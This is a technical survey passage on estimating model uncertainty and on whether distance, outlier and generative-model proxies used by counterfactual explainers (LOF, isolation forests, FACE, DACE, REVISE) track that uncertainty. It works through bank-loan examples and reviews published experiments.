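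In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case where the correct epistemic uncertainty is known. All training examples lie at one input, where the labels are fair coin flips. At a second input, a hidden coin flip decides whether the probability of a positive label is 10% or 90%. Examples from the first input give no information about the hidden flip, so the epistemic uncertainty at the second stays at 0.368 nats (0.53 bits) however many of them are added. Only labels from the second input would reduce it. Young uses this case to argue against defining epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data of the same kind would remove.

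An ideal ensemble would have half its members predict 10% and the other half 90%. In Young's experiments with ensembles of eight small networks, every member instead converged to 50%, the best single prediction, and their disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035. The average prediction remained correct, so the total uncertainty was still 1 bit, but under the entropy formula almost all of it now counted as aleatoric.

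This collapse occurs when the training objective has a unique best prediction at the second input, as it can for networks trained on many simulated data sets. A bank that trains an ensemble once on its own records is closer to Young's other case, a linear model with more weights than examples. There, many settings of the weights fit the data perfectly, and each member ends at one that depends on its random starting weights. Let Px be the part of the input about which the data carry no information, s the scale of the starting weights and τ the scale of the prior. Then

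$$\text{ensemble variance} = s^2 \lVert Px \rVert^2, \qquad \text{correct variance} = \tau^2 \lVert Px \rVert^2$$

Doubling the starting scale quadruples the reported uncertainty, even when the data stay the same. Simulated ensembles of 256 members matched the formula with a median error of 1.9%. The two variances still rank all inputs in the same order, so in this case the ensemble would be good for checking a proxy's ranking but poor for setting a threshold.

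### Can aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty be separated in practice?

An explainer that limits aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately needs estimates of the two that differ. *Position* (2025), a paper on language-model agents, cites a 2024 comparison in which the two estimates had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999, for methods ranging from deep ensembles to Gaussian processes. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.91 for one Bayesian network. With correlations this high, a limit on one kind of uncertainty excludes nearly the same counterfactuals as a limit on the other.

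According to *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026), standard estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty correlate because both are computed from the same predictive distribution. In the entropy formula, for example, a confident average prediction forces both estimates to be small. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* adds that the true quantities should correlate somewhat, because inputs with noisy outcomes tend to be less well represented in the training data. A high correlation between the estimates therefore suggests a problem but does not prove one.

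In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) built data with known uncertainty to find out how much correlation is genuine. They took the inputs of 13 real tabular data sets and generated the outcomes from functions and noise they chose, so they could calculate which functions remained plausible after training. They tested 17 methods on 312 regression tasks and compared each method's ranking of the inputs by uncertainty with the correct ranking. The rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

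The true aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the plausible functions had a rank correlation of 0.42. A standard deep ensemble's two estimates correlated at 0.36, so by this measure they were not linked more closely than they should be. For one tree-based method the correlation was 1.00, so its two outputs gave the same ranking. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that, relative to this spread, the problem is less severe than earlier work suggested. Their benchmark covers only regression, and classification with a capped entropy may be harder.

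Designers can also reduce the correlation by computing the two estimates separately. *Structural Separation* uses separate parts of a network and separate training targets, and reports a substantial reduction on five benchmarks. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) pairs ordinary softmax uncertainty with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for the spread of the data, and finds a rank correlation of 0.15. But low correlation does not make either estimate accurate. Wizgall and colleagues found that the methods with the least excess correlation were not generally those closest to the truth.

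*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists four main families of uncertainty estimators: density-based and distance-based methods, Bayesian methods, ensembles, and evidential networks, which predict a distribution over class probabilities. If a researcher measures the model's uncertainty by a distance and then finds that a distance proxy agrees with it, some of that agreement comes from using a distance for both.

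Distances can still improve an uncertainty estimate when the network preserves them. One of the two best methods in Wizgall and colleagues' benchmark puts a Gaussian process on top of a network whose layers are constrained to keep different inputs apart. Its epistemic estimates had a correlation of 0.65 with the expected excess error, compared with 0.38 for a similar method without the constraint. An unconstrained network can give an unfamiliar input the same internal features as a training example, and no calculation on those features can then distinguish the two.

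Many researchers check epistemic estimates by testing whether they detect unfamiliar inputs, but Wizgall and colleagues show that this test can mislead. They trained the 17 methods on white wines and tested how well each detected red ones. The score is the probability that a random red wine receives a higher uncertainty than a random white one, so 0.5 is chance. Over all wines, the deep ensemble scored 0.968 and the constrained network 0.976. Among red and white wines at matched distances from the training data, the ensemble scored highest, at 0.666, and the constrained network fell to 0.547. Yet within the white wines, the constrained network tracked the true epistemic uncertainty far more closely than the ensembles did.

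### Counts in a decision tree's leaves

A leaf is one of a decision tree's boxes. If k of its n training examples repaid, the estimated repayment rate p = k/n has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula fails when all the examples have the same outcome. Three repayments out of three give an estimated rate of 100% with a standard error of zero, the same as 300 out of 300.

A prior avoids this. If the bank initially treats every repayment rate as equally likely, its estimate becomes (k + 1)/(n + 2). Three repayments out of three then give an estimate of 80% with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, and 300 out of 300 give 99.7% with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

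Both calculations treat the examples in a leaf as independent draws with the same probability of repayment. But the learning algorithm used the same examples the bank counts to choose edges that separate the classes, so the counts tend to look too one-sided. The calculations also ignore uncertainty about where the edges should be. A random forest, which grows many trees on resampled data, captures some of that uncertainty through the trees' disagreement. The forest's uncertainty still stays constant beyond the highest income on record, because every tree's last leaf is open-ended.

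### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single label with a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Suppose the bank keeps 99 past borrowers out of the training data. For each one, it computes a score equal to one minus the probability that the model assigned to the borrower's actual outcome. The 90th-lowest score becomes the threshold. For a new applicant, the set contains every outcome whose score does not exceed the threshold.

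If the threshold is 0.6, the set contains every outcome to which the model assigns a probability of at least 40%. An applicant with a predicted 85% chance of repaying gets the set {repays}, and one with a predicted 55% chance gets {repays, defaults}, which signals uncertainty. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 borrowers, her score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The probability that it falls in the first 90 places, and that the set therefore contains her true outcome, is 90% (or more if scores can tie). This guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are wrong.

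The 90% coverage is an average over applicants. If common applicants make up 95% of the population, and the sets contain the true outcome for 95% of them and for none of the rest, overall coverage is still just over 90%. If a ReLU network gives an applicant far from the training data a 99.99% chance of repaying, that applicant's set is {repays}, whether or not the probability is justified.

A counterfactual has a further problem because an explainer searches for it instead of drawing it at random from the population. Suppose there are 1,000 equally common kinds of applicant. In 50 of them everyone defaults, but the model gives a 99.9% chance of repayment. For the other 950, the sets always contain the true outcome and the model's probability of repayment never exceeds 99%. Coverage is 95%, which is above the target. But an explainer that looks for the highest probability of repayment will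 always return one of the 50 kinds, and the set {repays} will be wrong every time. A search that also penalises distance will not always return one of them, but it still favours inputs for which the model overestimates the probability of repayment.

The bank could restore the guarantee for counterfactuals by calibrating on them. It would have to lend to applicants who had followed its advice, record whether they repaid, and compute the threshold from their scores. The new guarantee would also hold only on average, and would cover future applicants who follow advice from the same explainer.

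### Reported, warranted and actual

Three quantities can differ at the same counterfactual. The reported uncertainty is the number an estimator returns. The warranted uncertainty is what exact inference would give for the model class, prior assumptions and training data. The actual error rate is how often the prediction is wrong for people with the counterfactual's feature values.

For example, a bank's network might give an applicant a 99% chance of repaying, which is a reported uncertainty of about 0.08 bits. If the average prediction over all networks in the class, weighted by how well the data support each one, is 60%, the warranted uncertainty is 0.97 bits. If 95% of such applicants would repay, the deployed network's prediction is wrong for only 5% of them. Its prediction happens to be good, but the training data did not justify relying on it.

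The reverse happens with the bank's straight line at x = 0. Its reported variance is exactly right for a linear model class and the four loans, but its prediction is badly wrong if the true relation is curved.

Wizgall and colleagues separate similar components mathematically. For squared error, they write the expected loss of a deployed prediction â(x) as

$$\underbrace{\text{noise variance}}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[F(x)] + \big(\mathbb{E}[F(x)] - \hat a(x)\big)^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

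where F ranges over the functions that remain plausible given the data. The last term is the gap between the deployed prediction and the best one available. They take the plausible functions from the process that generated the data, not from the deployed model's class, so a badly chosen class counts as uncertainty too. All the methods they tested tracked the variance term better than the whole epistemic part, and they tracked the model's distance from the true function poorly. An estimator can therefore measure the spread of plausible answers fairly well and still miss the model's own mistakes.

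The "real predictive uncertainty" that a proxy stands in for is best taken to mean the model's warranted uncertainty. This depends on the model class, as the comparison of linear and quadratic models requires, but not on a lucky guess or the scale of a network's starting weights. Researchers can calculate it exactly only for simple models. Dropout and ensembles give a reported uncertainty, so a proxy's disagreement with them is evidence against the proxy only to the extent that the reported uncertainty approximates the warranted uncertainty. Whether the applicant should follow the advice depends on the actual error rate.

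## Do distance to the data and outlier scores track a model's uncertainty?

Distances and outlier scores use almost no information from the explained model, so any agreement with its uncertainty has to come from the training data and the designer's choice of how to measure closeness. Most experiments with these scores test how well the data support a counterfactual, and only a few compare the scores with an estimate of the model's uncertainty at the same inputs.

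### Distance to the nearest example

The nearest-instance distance of a counterfactual x' is its distance to the most similar example in the training data:

$$d_{\text{near}}(x') = \min_i \, d(x', x_i)$$

Some explainers look for neighbours only among examples of the desired class, so a refused applicant can't count as support for an approval. Others average the distance over several neighbours, so one odd record matters less. All of them need a distance d, and the choice of d can change which of two counterfactuals looks safer.

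Suppose the bank compares counterfactuals A and B by income and age. The borrower nearest to A earns £3,000 more than A and is 3 years older. The borrower nearest to B has the same income as B and is 5 years older. Manhattan distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the last row of the table, the bank first divides each difference by the feature's standard deviation, £20,000 for income and 10 years for age.

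| How the bank measures distance | A | B | Closer to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, income in pounds | 3,000 | 5 | B |
| Euclidean, income in thousands of pounds | 4.24 | 5 | A |
| Manhattan, income in thousands of pounds | 6 | 5 | B |
| Manhattan, in standard deviations | 0.45 | 0.5 | A |

The ranking changes three times, although the applicants, the records and the model stay the same. Standardising removes the dependence on units, but it gives a typical difference in age the same weight as a typical difference in income, and the model may weight them differently. Sokol and colleagues regard the definition of a realistic distance as an open problem, and note that researchers often use generic distances while admitting their limits. They add that an explanation can be technically valid but unrealistic if the chosen distance conflicts with the notion of similarity implicit in the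 explained model.

A Gaussian process makes that notion of similarity explicit. It can have a separate length scale for each feature, and its uncertainty depends on the differences in feature values divided by those length scales. This example assumes that only the nearest borrower is close enough to matter, and that the prior variance is 1 and the noise variance 0.1, as before. With length scales of £1,000 for income and 10 years for age, the variance is about 1.00 at A and 0.29 at B. With length scales of £10,000 and 3 years, it is 0.69 at A and 0.94 at B. The two models rank A and B in opposite orders, so no fixed distance can rank them correctly for both.

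### The nearest unlike neighbour

An input's nearest unlike neighbour is the closest training example of another class. If an explainer returns that example as the counterfactual, the counterfactual's distance to the nearest training example is always zero.

Delaney and colleagues tested this method in 2021 on images of handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified. They used Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the uncertainty of the counterfactuals. The network's average probability over the dropout passes was about 0.93 for nearest unlike neighbours and about 0.67 for counterfactuals from a method that combines an autoencoder with typical examples of each class. For a five that the network had misclassified as a three, the figures were 0.99 and 0.56. As far as dropout measures model uncertainty, these results favour staying close to the data.

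The result may not carry over to the bank. Classes of handwritten digits rarely overlap, so nearly every training image is a clear example of its class, and the network has usually learned to classify it with confidence. Borrowers who repay, however, can look just like borrowers who don't. Suppose an applicant earns £35,000, the model gives people like her a 30% chance of repaying, and the bank has thousands of records. Her nearest unlike neighbour by recorded outcome will be someone almost identical who happened to repay. If that person's record is used as the counterfactual, its distance to the data is zero, but it isn't valid because the model still gives it a 30% chance of repaying.

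The explainer can avoid this by using the model's predicted classes instead of the recorded outcomes. It will then return a borrower just across the decision boundary, where the prediction is highly uncertain, as it is for closest counterfactuals in general.

### Paths through observed data

A counterfactual can have close neighbours and still be hard to reach from where the applicant is now. Poyiadzi, Sokol and colleagues (2019), in *FACE*, therefore look for a route through people who resemble each other from one step to the next. Their method treats every training example as a point in a graph and connects two points if they are close enough. In one version, the cost of a connection is

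$$w_{ij} = -\log \hat p\!\left(\frac{x_i + x_j}{2}\right) \cdot \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

where p̂ estimates the density of the data halfway between the two examples. A step through a sparse region costs more than an equally long step through a dense one.

For example, a direct step of length 2 across a gap with an estimated density of 0.05 has a weight of 2 × 2.996 = 5.99. Three steps of length 1 through regions with a density of 0.5 have a total weight of 3 × 0.693 = 2.08. The method selects the three steps, although they cover a longer distance. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight to any training example that meets thresholds for the model's predicted probability and for density. The user can also forbid certain steps, such as those that would make a person younger.

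Poyiadzi and colleagues give uncertainty as a reason for both thresholds, though only the probability threshold uses the explained model. They argue that classifiers tend to be less reliable where data are sparse, especially near a decision boundary, and that a loan applicant who moves into such a region may be approved and then default.

Their experiments concern data support along a path and do not test whether density tracks uncertainty. On a small synthetic data set with a neural network, they started with strict settings and relaxed them until the method found a counterfactual, then relaxed them further until it returned a poor one. On handwritten digits, the method produced a smooth sequence of real zeros that ended in an eight.

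*Actionable Counterfactual Explanations Using Bayesian Networks and Path Planning* (2025) changes how the method measures a path. It adds up the negative log density along the whole straight line between two points, so a narrow gap away from the midpoint also increases the total. One implementation of FACE needs memory that grows with the square of the number of examples, or 100 million entries for 10,000 borrowers, so *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) runs it on a sample of the data. Sampling makes the explainer's data sparser. If loans are evenly spaced along one feature and the explainer keeps every tenth, the gaps become ten times as wide. The explained model's uncertainty does not change, because the bank trained it on all the loans.

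### Counterfactuals cut off from the training data

A counterfactual can lie close to training examples and still get its class from a quirk of the model. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2019), in *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability*, call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a correctly classified training example of the same class without crossing a decision boundary. They illustrate unjustified counterfactuals with a random forest of three trees that was 98% accurate on test data. Within the area it assigned to one class, the forest assigned a small pocket to the other class, although the pocket contained no training example of that other class. An explainer searching for a small change could easily choose a counterfactual in this pocket.

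Their test for such pockets begins with an input x and the nearest correctly classified training example of another class. The distance between the two is the radius of a ball around x. The test draws many random points inside the ball and keeps those the model assigns to the other class. It then links points within a small distance ε of each other into clusters. Points in the same cluster as the training example are justified. For the remaining clusters, the test moves outwards in layers and checks whether they connect to another training example farther away. Those that never do are unjustified.

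Laugel and colleagues ran the test on five combinations of data and model. Four used a random forest with 200 trees. For the Boston housing data, they also trained a support vector classifier, whose boundaries can be smooth and curved. In a second test, they took the inputs for which more than about a quarter of the sampled counterfactuals were unjustified and checked the counterfactuals that three explainers returned for them. HCLS searches for the input with the highest probability of the desired class within a maximum distance, Growing Spheres searches for the closest input of another class, and LORE searches for a counterfactual that changes the fewest features.

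| Data and model | Inputs with unjustified counterfactuals nearby | Justified, HCLS | Justified, Growing Spheres | Justified, LORE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris flowers, forest | 41% | 63% | 63% | 70% |
| Half-moons (synthetic), forest | 37% | 83% | 67% | 83% |
| Boston housing, forest | 63% | 86% | 84% | 100% |
| Boston housing, support vector | 29% | 95% | 93% | 100% |
| Criminal recidivism, forest | 81% | 94% | 94% | 98% |

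The two rows for Boston housing show that the model matters even when the data are the same. The share of inputs at risk is more than twice as high for the forest as for the support vector classifier. Among the sampled counterfactuals, an average of 16% were unjustified for the forest and 6% for the support vector classifier. The size of the difference is uncertain because this is a single data set and the two models may have differed in accuracy.

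For some models the rate is always zero. Logistic regression separates approved from rejected inputs with a flat boundary, so the straight line from any approved input to any correctly approved borrower stays on the approved side. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example assigns that label to every point on the straight line between an input and that example.

The logistic regression case also shows that being justified is different from being close to the data. An applicant with an income of £4 million is justified under that model, however far she is from every borrower on record. A counterfactual in the forest's pocket may have training examples all around it and still be unjustified. Measuring distance only to examples of the desired class would be more likely to flag that counterfactual than measuring distance to any example, but it would also rule out the applicant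 with the £4 million income.

These results concern one kind of data support, namely whether a counterfactual is connected to a correct example through the model's own regions. They do not measure model uncertainty, because the test uses only the predicted labels. A second forest trained on the same data might well lack the pocket, and epistemic uncertainty would then be high there because the two forests would disagree. Laugel and colleagues did not retrain the models to check this. The model's own probability may not be a substitute for the test, since HCLS searches for a high probability and still returned unjustified counterfactuals for 37% of the vulnerable iris flowers.

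### The local outlier factor

A fixed distance treats a gap of 0.5 the same in a crowded region and in a thinly populated one. The Local Outlier Factor (LOF) instead compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. Let d_k(o) be the distance from an example o to its k-th nearest neighbour, and N_k(p) the k examples nearest to a point p. The calculation has three steps:

$$\text{reach}_k(p,o) = \max\{d_k(o),\, d(p,o)\}$$

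$$\text{density}_k(p) = \left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \text{reach}_k(p,o)\right)^{-1}$$

$$\text{LOF}_k(p) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(p)} \frac{\text{density}_k(o)}{\text{density}_k(p)}$$

A score near 1 means that p lies in a region about as dense as its neighbours'. A higher score means that p is more isolated than its neighbours.

Suppose a bank has eleven loans spaced 0.1 apart along a single feature, and its explainer proposes a counterfactual 0.5 beyond the last loan. With k = 1, the reachability distance from the counterfactual to that loan is 0.5, so the counterfactual's density is 1/0.5 = 2. The last loan is 0.1 from its own nearest neighbour, so its density is 1/0.1 = 10. The counterfactual's outlier score is the loan's density divided by its own, 10/2 = 5, which marks it as an outlier.

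A second bank has eleven loans spaced 1 apart and also considers a counterfactual 0.5 beyond the last one. The last loan is 1 from its nearest neighbour, so the maximum in the first step raises the reach from 0.5 to 1. Both densities and the score are then 1, which means the counterfactual is not unusual relative to this bank's records.

The variance formulas from the four-loan example also give the uncertainty of the banks' models, again with a noise variance of 0.1.

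| Counterfactual 0.5 beyond the last loan | Loans 0.1 apart | Loans 1 apart |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest loan | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LOF, one neighbour | 5 | 1 |
| Variance, straight line | 0.10 | 0.037 |
| Variance, Gaussian process, length scale 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

LOF ranks the two counterfactuals in the same order as the straight line's uncertainty and in the opposite order to the Gaussian process's. Widely spaced loans determine a line's slope more precisely, so the line is more certain just beyond them. The Gaussian process's prediction depends mostly on loans within about one unit of the counterfactual, and the first bank has many more of those, so the Gaussian process is more certain about that bank's counterfactual.

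The maximum in the first step also keeps LOF constant over a range of counterfactuals. For the second bank, LOF stays at 1 from the last loan to one unit beyond it, while the Gaussian process's variance rises from about 0.09 to about 0.6. LOF with one neighbour therefore does not steer an explainer towards the end of that range nearest the loan.

### Class labels and the cost function in DACE

LOF can guide the search as well as judge its result. Kanamori, Takagi and colleagues (2020), in *DACE*, put it into the quantity that their explainer minimises. In simplified form, the problem is

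$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') + \lambda\, \text{LOF}(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$$

where λ sets how many units of distance one unit of outlier score is worth. They use mixed-integer linear optimisation, which can find the best solution to a problem made of linear formulas and yes-or-no choices.

Suppose one counterfactual is 1 unit from the applicant and has a LOF of 5, and another is 2 units away with a LOF of 1. The explainer minimizes distance plus λ times LOF, which is 1 + 5λ for the first and 2 + λ for the second, so it chooses the second when λ exceeds 0.25. It uses the model only to check that a counterfactual gets the desired class, so the model's uncertainty about the two candidates doesn't affect the choice.

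Arguing for trust scores, Delaney and colleagues object that LOF ignores class labels, even though these are often available. A counterfactual within a dense group of refused applicants gets an LOF score near 1. If the model approves it because of a pocket like the one in Laugel and colleagues' example, that low score is based entirely on applicants the bank refused.

A designer can also compute LOF from the desired class alone, so that nearby refused applicants no longer count as support for x'. The score still misses class overlap, because x' can be typical of people who repay even when many similar people default. It therefore doesn't measure how likely someone like x' is to repay.

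### Isolation forests and explained forests

An isolation forest also scores outliers, but it uses trees. Each tree picks a feature at random, cuts the data at a random value, and repeats this until every example is alone. Outliers need few cuts. If four borrowers earn £30,000, £32,000, £34,000 and £100,000, a first cut drawn evenly between the lowest and highest income has a 94% chance of separating the last from the others. As *Don't Explain Noise* (2022) explains, the method compares an input's path length with the average path length in a binary search tree. The usual score is

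$$s(x) = 2^{-\bar h(x)/c(m)}$$

where h̄(x) is the input's average depth across the trees and c(m) is the average depth expected for m examples. With 256 examples per tree, c is about 10.2. An average depth of 5 then gives a score of 0.71 and a depth of 12 gives 0.44, where higher scores mark outliers.

Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, build this score into an explainer for random forests and similar models. They train a separate isolation forest on examples of the desired class. Their optimiser then finds the nearest counterfactual that the explained forest assigns to the desired class and whose average depth in the isolation forest reaches a threshold. They set the threshold so that it would reject 10% of the training data.

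Parmentier and Vidal argue from a property of the explained model. In their example with iris flowers, the random forest assigned classes arbitrarily where there were few data, and the unconstrained search found a counterfactual in one of these regions. Adding the isolation forest as a constraint moved the counterfactual to the core of the desired class. This illustration fits the view that random forests have high epistemic uncertainty in sparse regions, but they did not measure the random forest's uncertainty.

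Across eight data sets, the share of unconstrained counterfactuals that passed the isolation forest's threshold ranged from 0% for credit-card default to 100% for online news and spam, averaging just under half. With the constraint, the share was 100% everywhere, and the average size of the change rose from 0.03 to 0.56 for credit-card default and from 0.09 to 1.13 for German credit applications. The constraint guarantees the 100%, because the evaluation uses the same isolation forest. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026), a comparison of optimisers, also judges unconstrained counterfactuals with the isolation forest that constrains the others, so both sets of results test data support as an isolation forest defines it. Sokol and colleagues warn that an explainer can look misleadingly good when a flawed distance both generates and evaluates its counterfactuals, and the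 same applies to outlier scores.

The isolation forest was weak even in that role on the spam data set. Counterfactuals generated without the constraint all passed its threshold, at an average cost of only 0.02. They were almost identical to inputs that the explained forest assigned to the other class, yet the isolation forest still scored them as typical of the desired class. The threshold did not distinguish them from small adversarial changes.

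When the outlier score and the explained model both use forests of trees, the score and the model's prediction both change in jumps and stay constant beyond the highest value in their training data. This similarity does not necessarily make the score a suitable proxy for the model's uncertainty. For Parmentier and Vidal, the main benefit is practical, since the optimiser can use the same equations for both forests.

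However, the explained forest's cuts are placed where they separate the classes, while the isolation forest's are placed at random, without regard to class. If nine of ten features are unrelated to repayment, about nine-tenths of the isolation forest's cuts fall on them. An applicant with ordinary finances but an unusual combination of the other nine features may then count as an outlier, even though the explained forest's trees, which hardly use those features, all predict that she will repay.

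The same mismatch can occur with features that do matter. An isolation forest needs few cuts to isolate an applicant with the highest income on record, so it gives a high outlier score, while all the trees in the explained forest may predict repayment. If the bank measures epistemic uncertainty by disagreement among the trees, the uncertainty for that applicant is then zero. That zero is doubtful, so the outlier score may be the better warning, but the two measures still differ.

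The reverse error comes from the optimiser. Parmentier and Vidal require only that the desired class receive more of the weighted votes than any other. With two classes and 100 equally weighted trees that each vote for one class, a 51 to 49 split is enough, and a search for the smallest change will tend to stop at such a split. The total uncertainty is then nearly 1 bit, even if the counterfactual lies deep inside the desired class according to the isolation forest. A designer could require a minimum voting margin, but the outlier constraint doesn't provide one.

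*Don't Explain Noise* treats the two aims separately. It looks for counterfactuals that are robust to the randomness in training an ensemble, and uses Parmentier and Vidal's isolation-forest constraint as a benchmark. The comparison bears on model uncertainty because, if a counterfactual fails when the bank retrains its forest with another random seed, equally good forests disagree on it.

### Outlier scores beside Monte Carlo dropout

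A direct check needs an outlier score and an uncertainty estimate for the same counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) reports both, although it mainly compares counterfactuals made by people with those made by software.

The researchers trained neural networks on handwritten digits and on quick sketches of five kinds of object, such as pizzas and helicopters, and selected 50 misclassified digits and 30 misclassified sketches. Participants saw each image with its wrong and correct labels, and edited it to help the program label it correctly. Forty-two people edited the digits and five edited the sketches. The researchers averaged the edits to each image and compared the averages with the output of four explainers. Min-Edit is Wachter and colleagues' search for a small change, CEM adds a check with an autoencoder, VLK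 also pulls the image towards typical examples of the desired class, and Revise searches within the output of a generative model.

People made much larger changes than Min-Edit, CEM and VLK did. Half of the people who edited digits were told to make the smallest possible change. Their edits were smaller than the other half's but still larger than the three explainers'. People tended to add meaningful parts, such as rotor blades on a helicopter that the network had misclassified as a mushroom.

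Delaney and colleagues scored every set of counterfactuals with LOF, using ten neighbours and comparing images pixel by pixel. Their version of the score is centred on zero, and higher values mean an image is more typical of the data. They also ran Monte Carlo dropout and recorded the mean and standard deviation of the predicted probability over the passes. A confident, stable prediction has a high mean and a low standard deviation.

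| | LOF, digits | Mean, digits | Std. dev., digits | LOF, sketches | Mean, sketches | Std. dev., sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.04 | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| CEM | 0.04 | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| VLK | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Revise | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

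In both data sets, Revise has by far the best LOF and the lowest mean probability. The digits edited by people have the highest mean probability, 0.94, but a LOF of only 0.06. An explainer that used LOF to choose between Revise's digits and those edited by people would pick Revise's, about which the network is much less confident. Across the five rows, the rank correlation between LOF and mean probability is −0.15 for digits and −0.41 for sketches.

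The results differ for the standard deviation. If a low standard deviation counts as good, its rank correlation with LOF is 0.68 for digits and 0.34 for sketches. The standard deviation is closer to epistemic uncertainty, whereas the mean also falls when classes overlap or when the counterfactual fails to reach the desired class. The sketches from Revise seem to fail in this last way. With five classes, the most probable one always has at least 20%, so a mean of 16% can't be for the predicted class and is presumably for the desired one. Together with a standard deviation of 0.03, this suggests that the network gave the desired class a low probability fairly consistently.

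LOF ignores class labels, which could explain this. An image that resembles many training images can get a good score even if the network assigns it to a class other than the intended one. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. Another score does compare classes, based on how well autoencoders trained on each class reconstruct the image. By that score, Revise was the worst of the five for digits but the best for sketches. Revise also failed to produce a counterfactual for many of the sketches, and its averages cover only the successful cases.

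The comparison is only a weak test of LOF against model uncertainty. The correlations come from five averages, and one explainer, Revise, causes most of the conflict with the mean. Without Revise, the rank correlation for digits rises from −0.15 to 0.74. Averages can also hide what happens to individual images, because LOF could rank each explainer's counterfactuals correctly and still put the explainers in the wrong order. Testing that would require computing the correlation across individual counterfactuals, separately for each explainer.

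## Do generative models of the data track a model's uncertainty?

Distances and outlier scores compare a counterfactual with individual training examples. These comparisons work poorly for images because two pictures of the same digit can differ in hundreds of pixels. A generative model instead learns the patterns that the examples share and can produce new inputs with those patterns.

The approach assumes that realistic data lie near a surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the data have variables. A small greyscale picture of a digit has 784 pixel values, and almost every combination of them looks like noise. Real digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant and stroke thickness, so they should lie near such a surface. Loan records may too, because people who earn more tend to borrow more and repay more each month.

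An autoencoder approximates the manifold with two neural networks. The encoder compresses an input into a short list of numbers, its latent representation z, and the decoder G turns z back into an input. Training makes the reconstruction as close to the original as possible. If z has ten numbers, the decoder's outputs form a surface of at most ten dimensions, which should pass close to the data. A variational autoencoder (VAE) also assigns a probability distribution to z, which makes it possible to sample new values of z and decode them.

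An explainer that uses a generative model of the data relies on it as a surrogate, a second model that guides or judges the counterfactuals. The surrogate usually learns from the inputs alone, so it measures data support. It indicates the explained model's uncertainty only if that uncertainty rises away from the data manifold.

### Searching in latent space

Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems*, want the smallest change that reverses a decision and leads to an input with a high enough probability under the data distribution. That distribution is unknown, so their explainer, REVISE, considers only inputs that a decoder can produce:

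$$\min_{z} \; \ell\big(f(G(z)),\, 1\big) + \lambda\, c\big(x,\, G(z)\big)$$

Here ℓ is the classifier's loss for the desired outcome and c measures the distance from the original input x. REVISE encodes the applicant's data, takes small steps in latent space that reduce the sum, and decodes the result after each step. It stops as soon as the classifier predicts the desired outcome.

The explained model therefore influences the direction of the search and determines when it ends, while the surrogate limits which inputs the search can reach. As with other closest counterfactuals, stopping at the first approval tends to leave the prediction highly uncertain, even if the decoder's output looks typical.

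The decoder's surface can also differ from the real manifold. Joshi and colleagues tested REVISE on credit-card records. When the explained model was a neural network, the counterfactual for one client lowered the largest bill of the past six months from 2,240 to 1,549 and raised the most recent bill from 2,050 to 2,060. The most recent bill can't be larger than the largest, so no client could have this record. Joshi and colleagues point out the contradiction and suggest searching among the original features, with explicit constraints. An older method without a generative model, which they used for comparison, did no better for this client. It raised the most recent payment from 80 to 6,010 but left the largest recent payment at 110.

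Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues note in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations* that the search can also move z outside the distribution the VAE assumes for it. The decoder still returns an input, but its training gives little reason to expect that input to be realistic.

*Clarity* (2022) gets more realistic images by replacing the image classifier with one trained directly on the latent representations. The classifier and the surrogate then match more closely, but the explanation is now about the new classifier, so it helps the applicant only if the bank also uses that classifier for its decisions.

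### An autoencoder that changes the wrong feature

An example shows how a surrogate can distort an explanation. Feature A is an applicant's income in thousands of pounds, with a variance of 100, and feature B is her years in her current job, with a variance of 1. Their covariance is 5, so their correlation is 0.5. A bank's classifier uses only B and will approve an average applicant if B rises by 1.

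The explainer's surrogate is a linear autoencoder with a single latent number. Trained to minimise squared error, it learns the direction in which the data vary most, the leading eigenvector of the covariance matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 100 & 5 \\ 5 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.0504 \end{pmatrix} \approx 100.25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.0504 \end{pmatrix}$$

All its outputs lie on a line in this direction. To raise B by 1, the explainer has to raise A by 1/0.0504 ≈ 19.8. Its counterfactual therefore requires the applicant to stay a year longer in her job and earn about £20,000 more, although her income has no effect on the decision.

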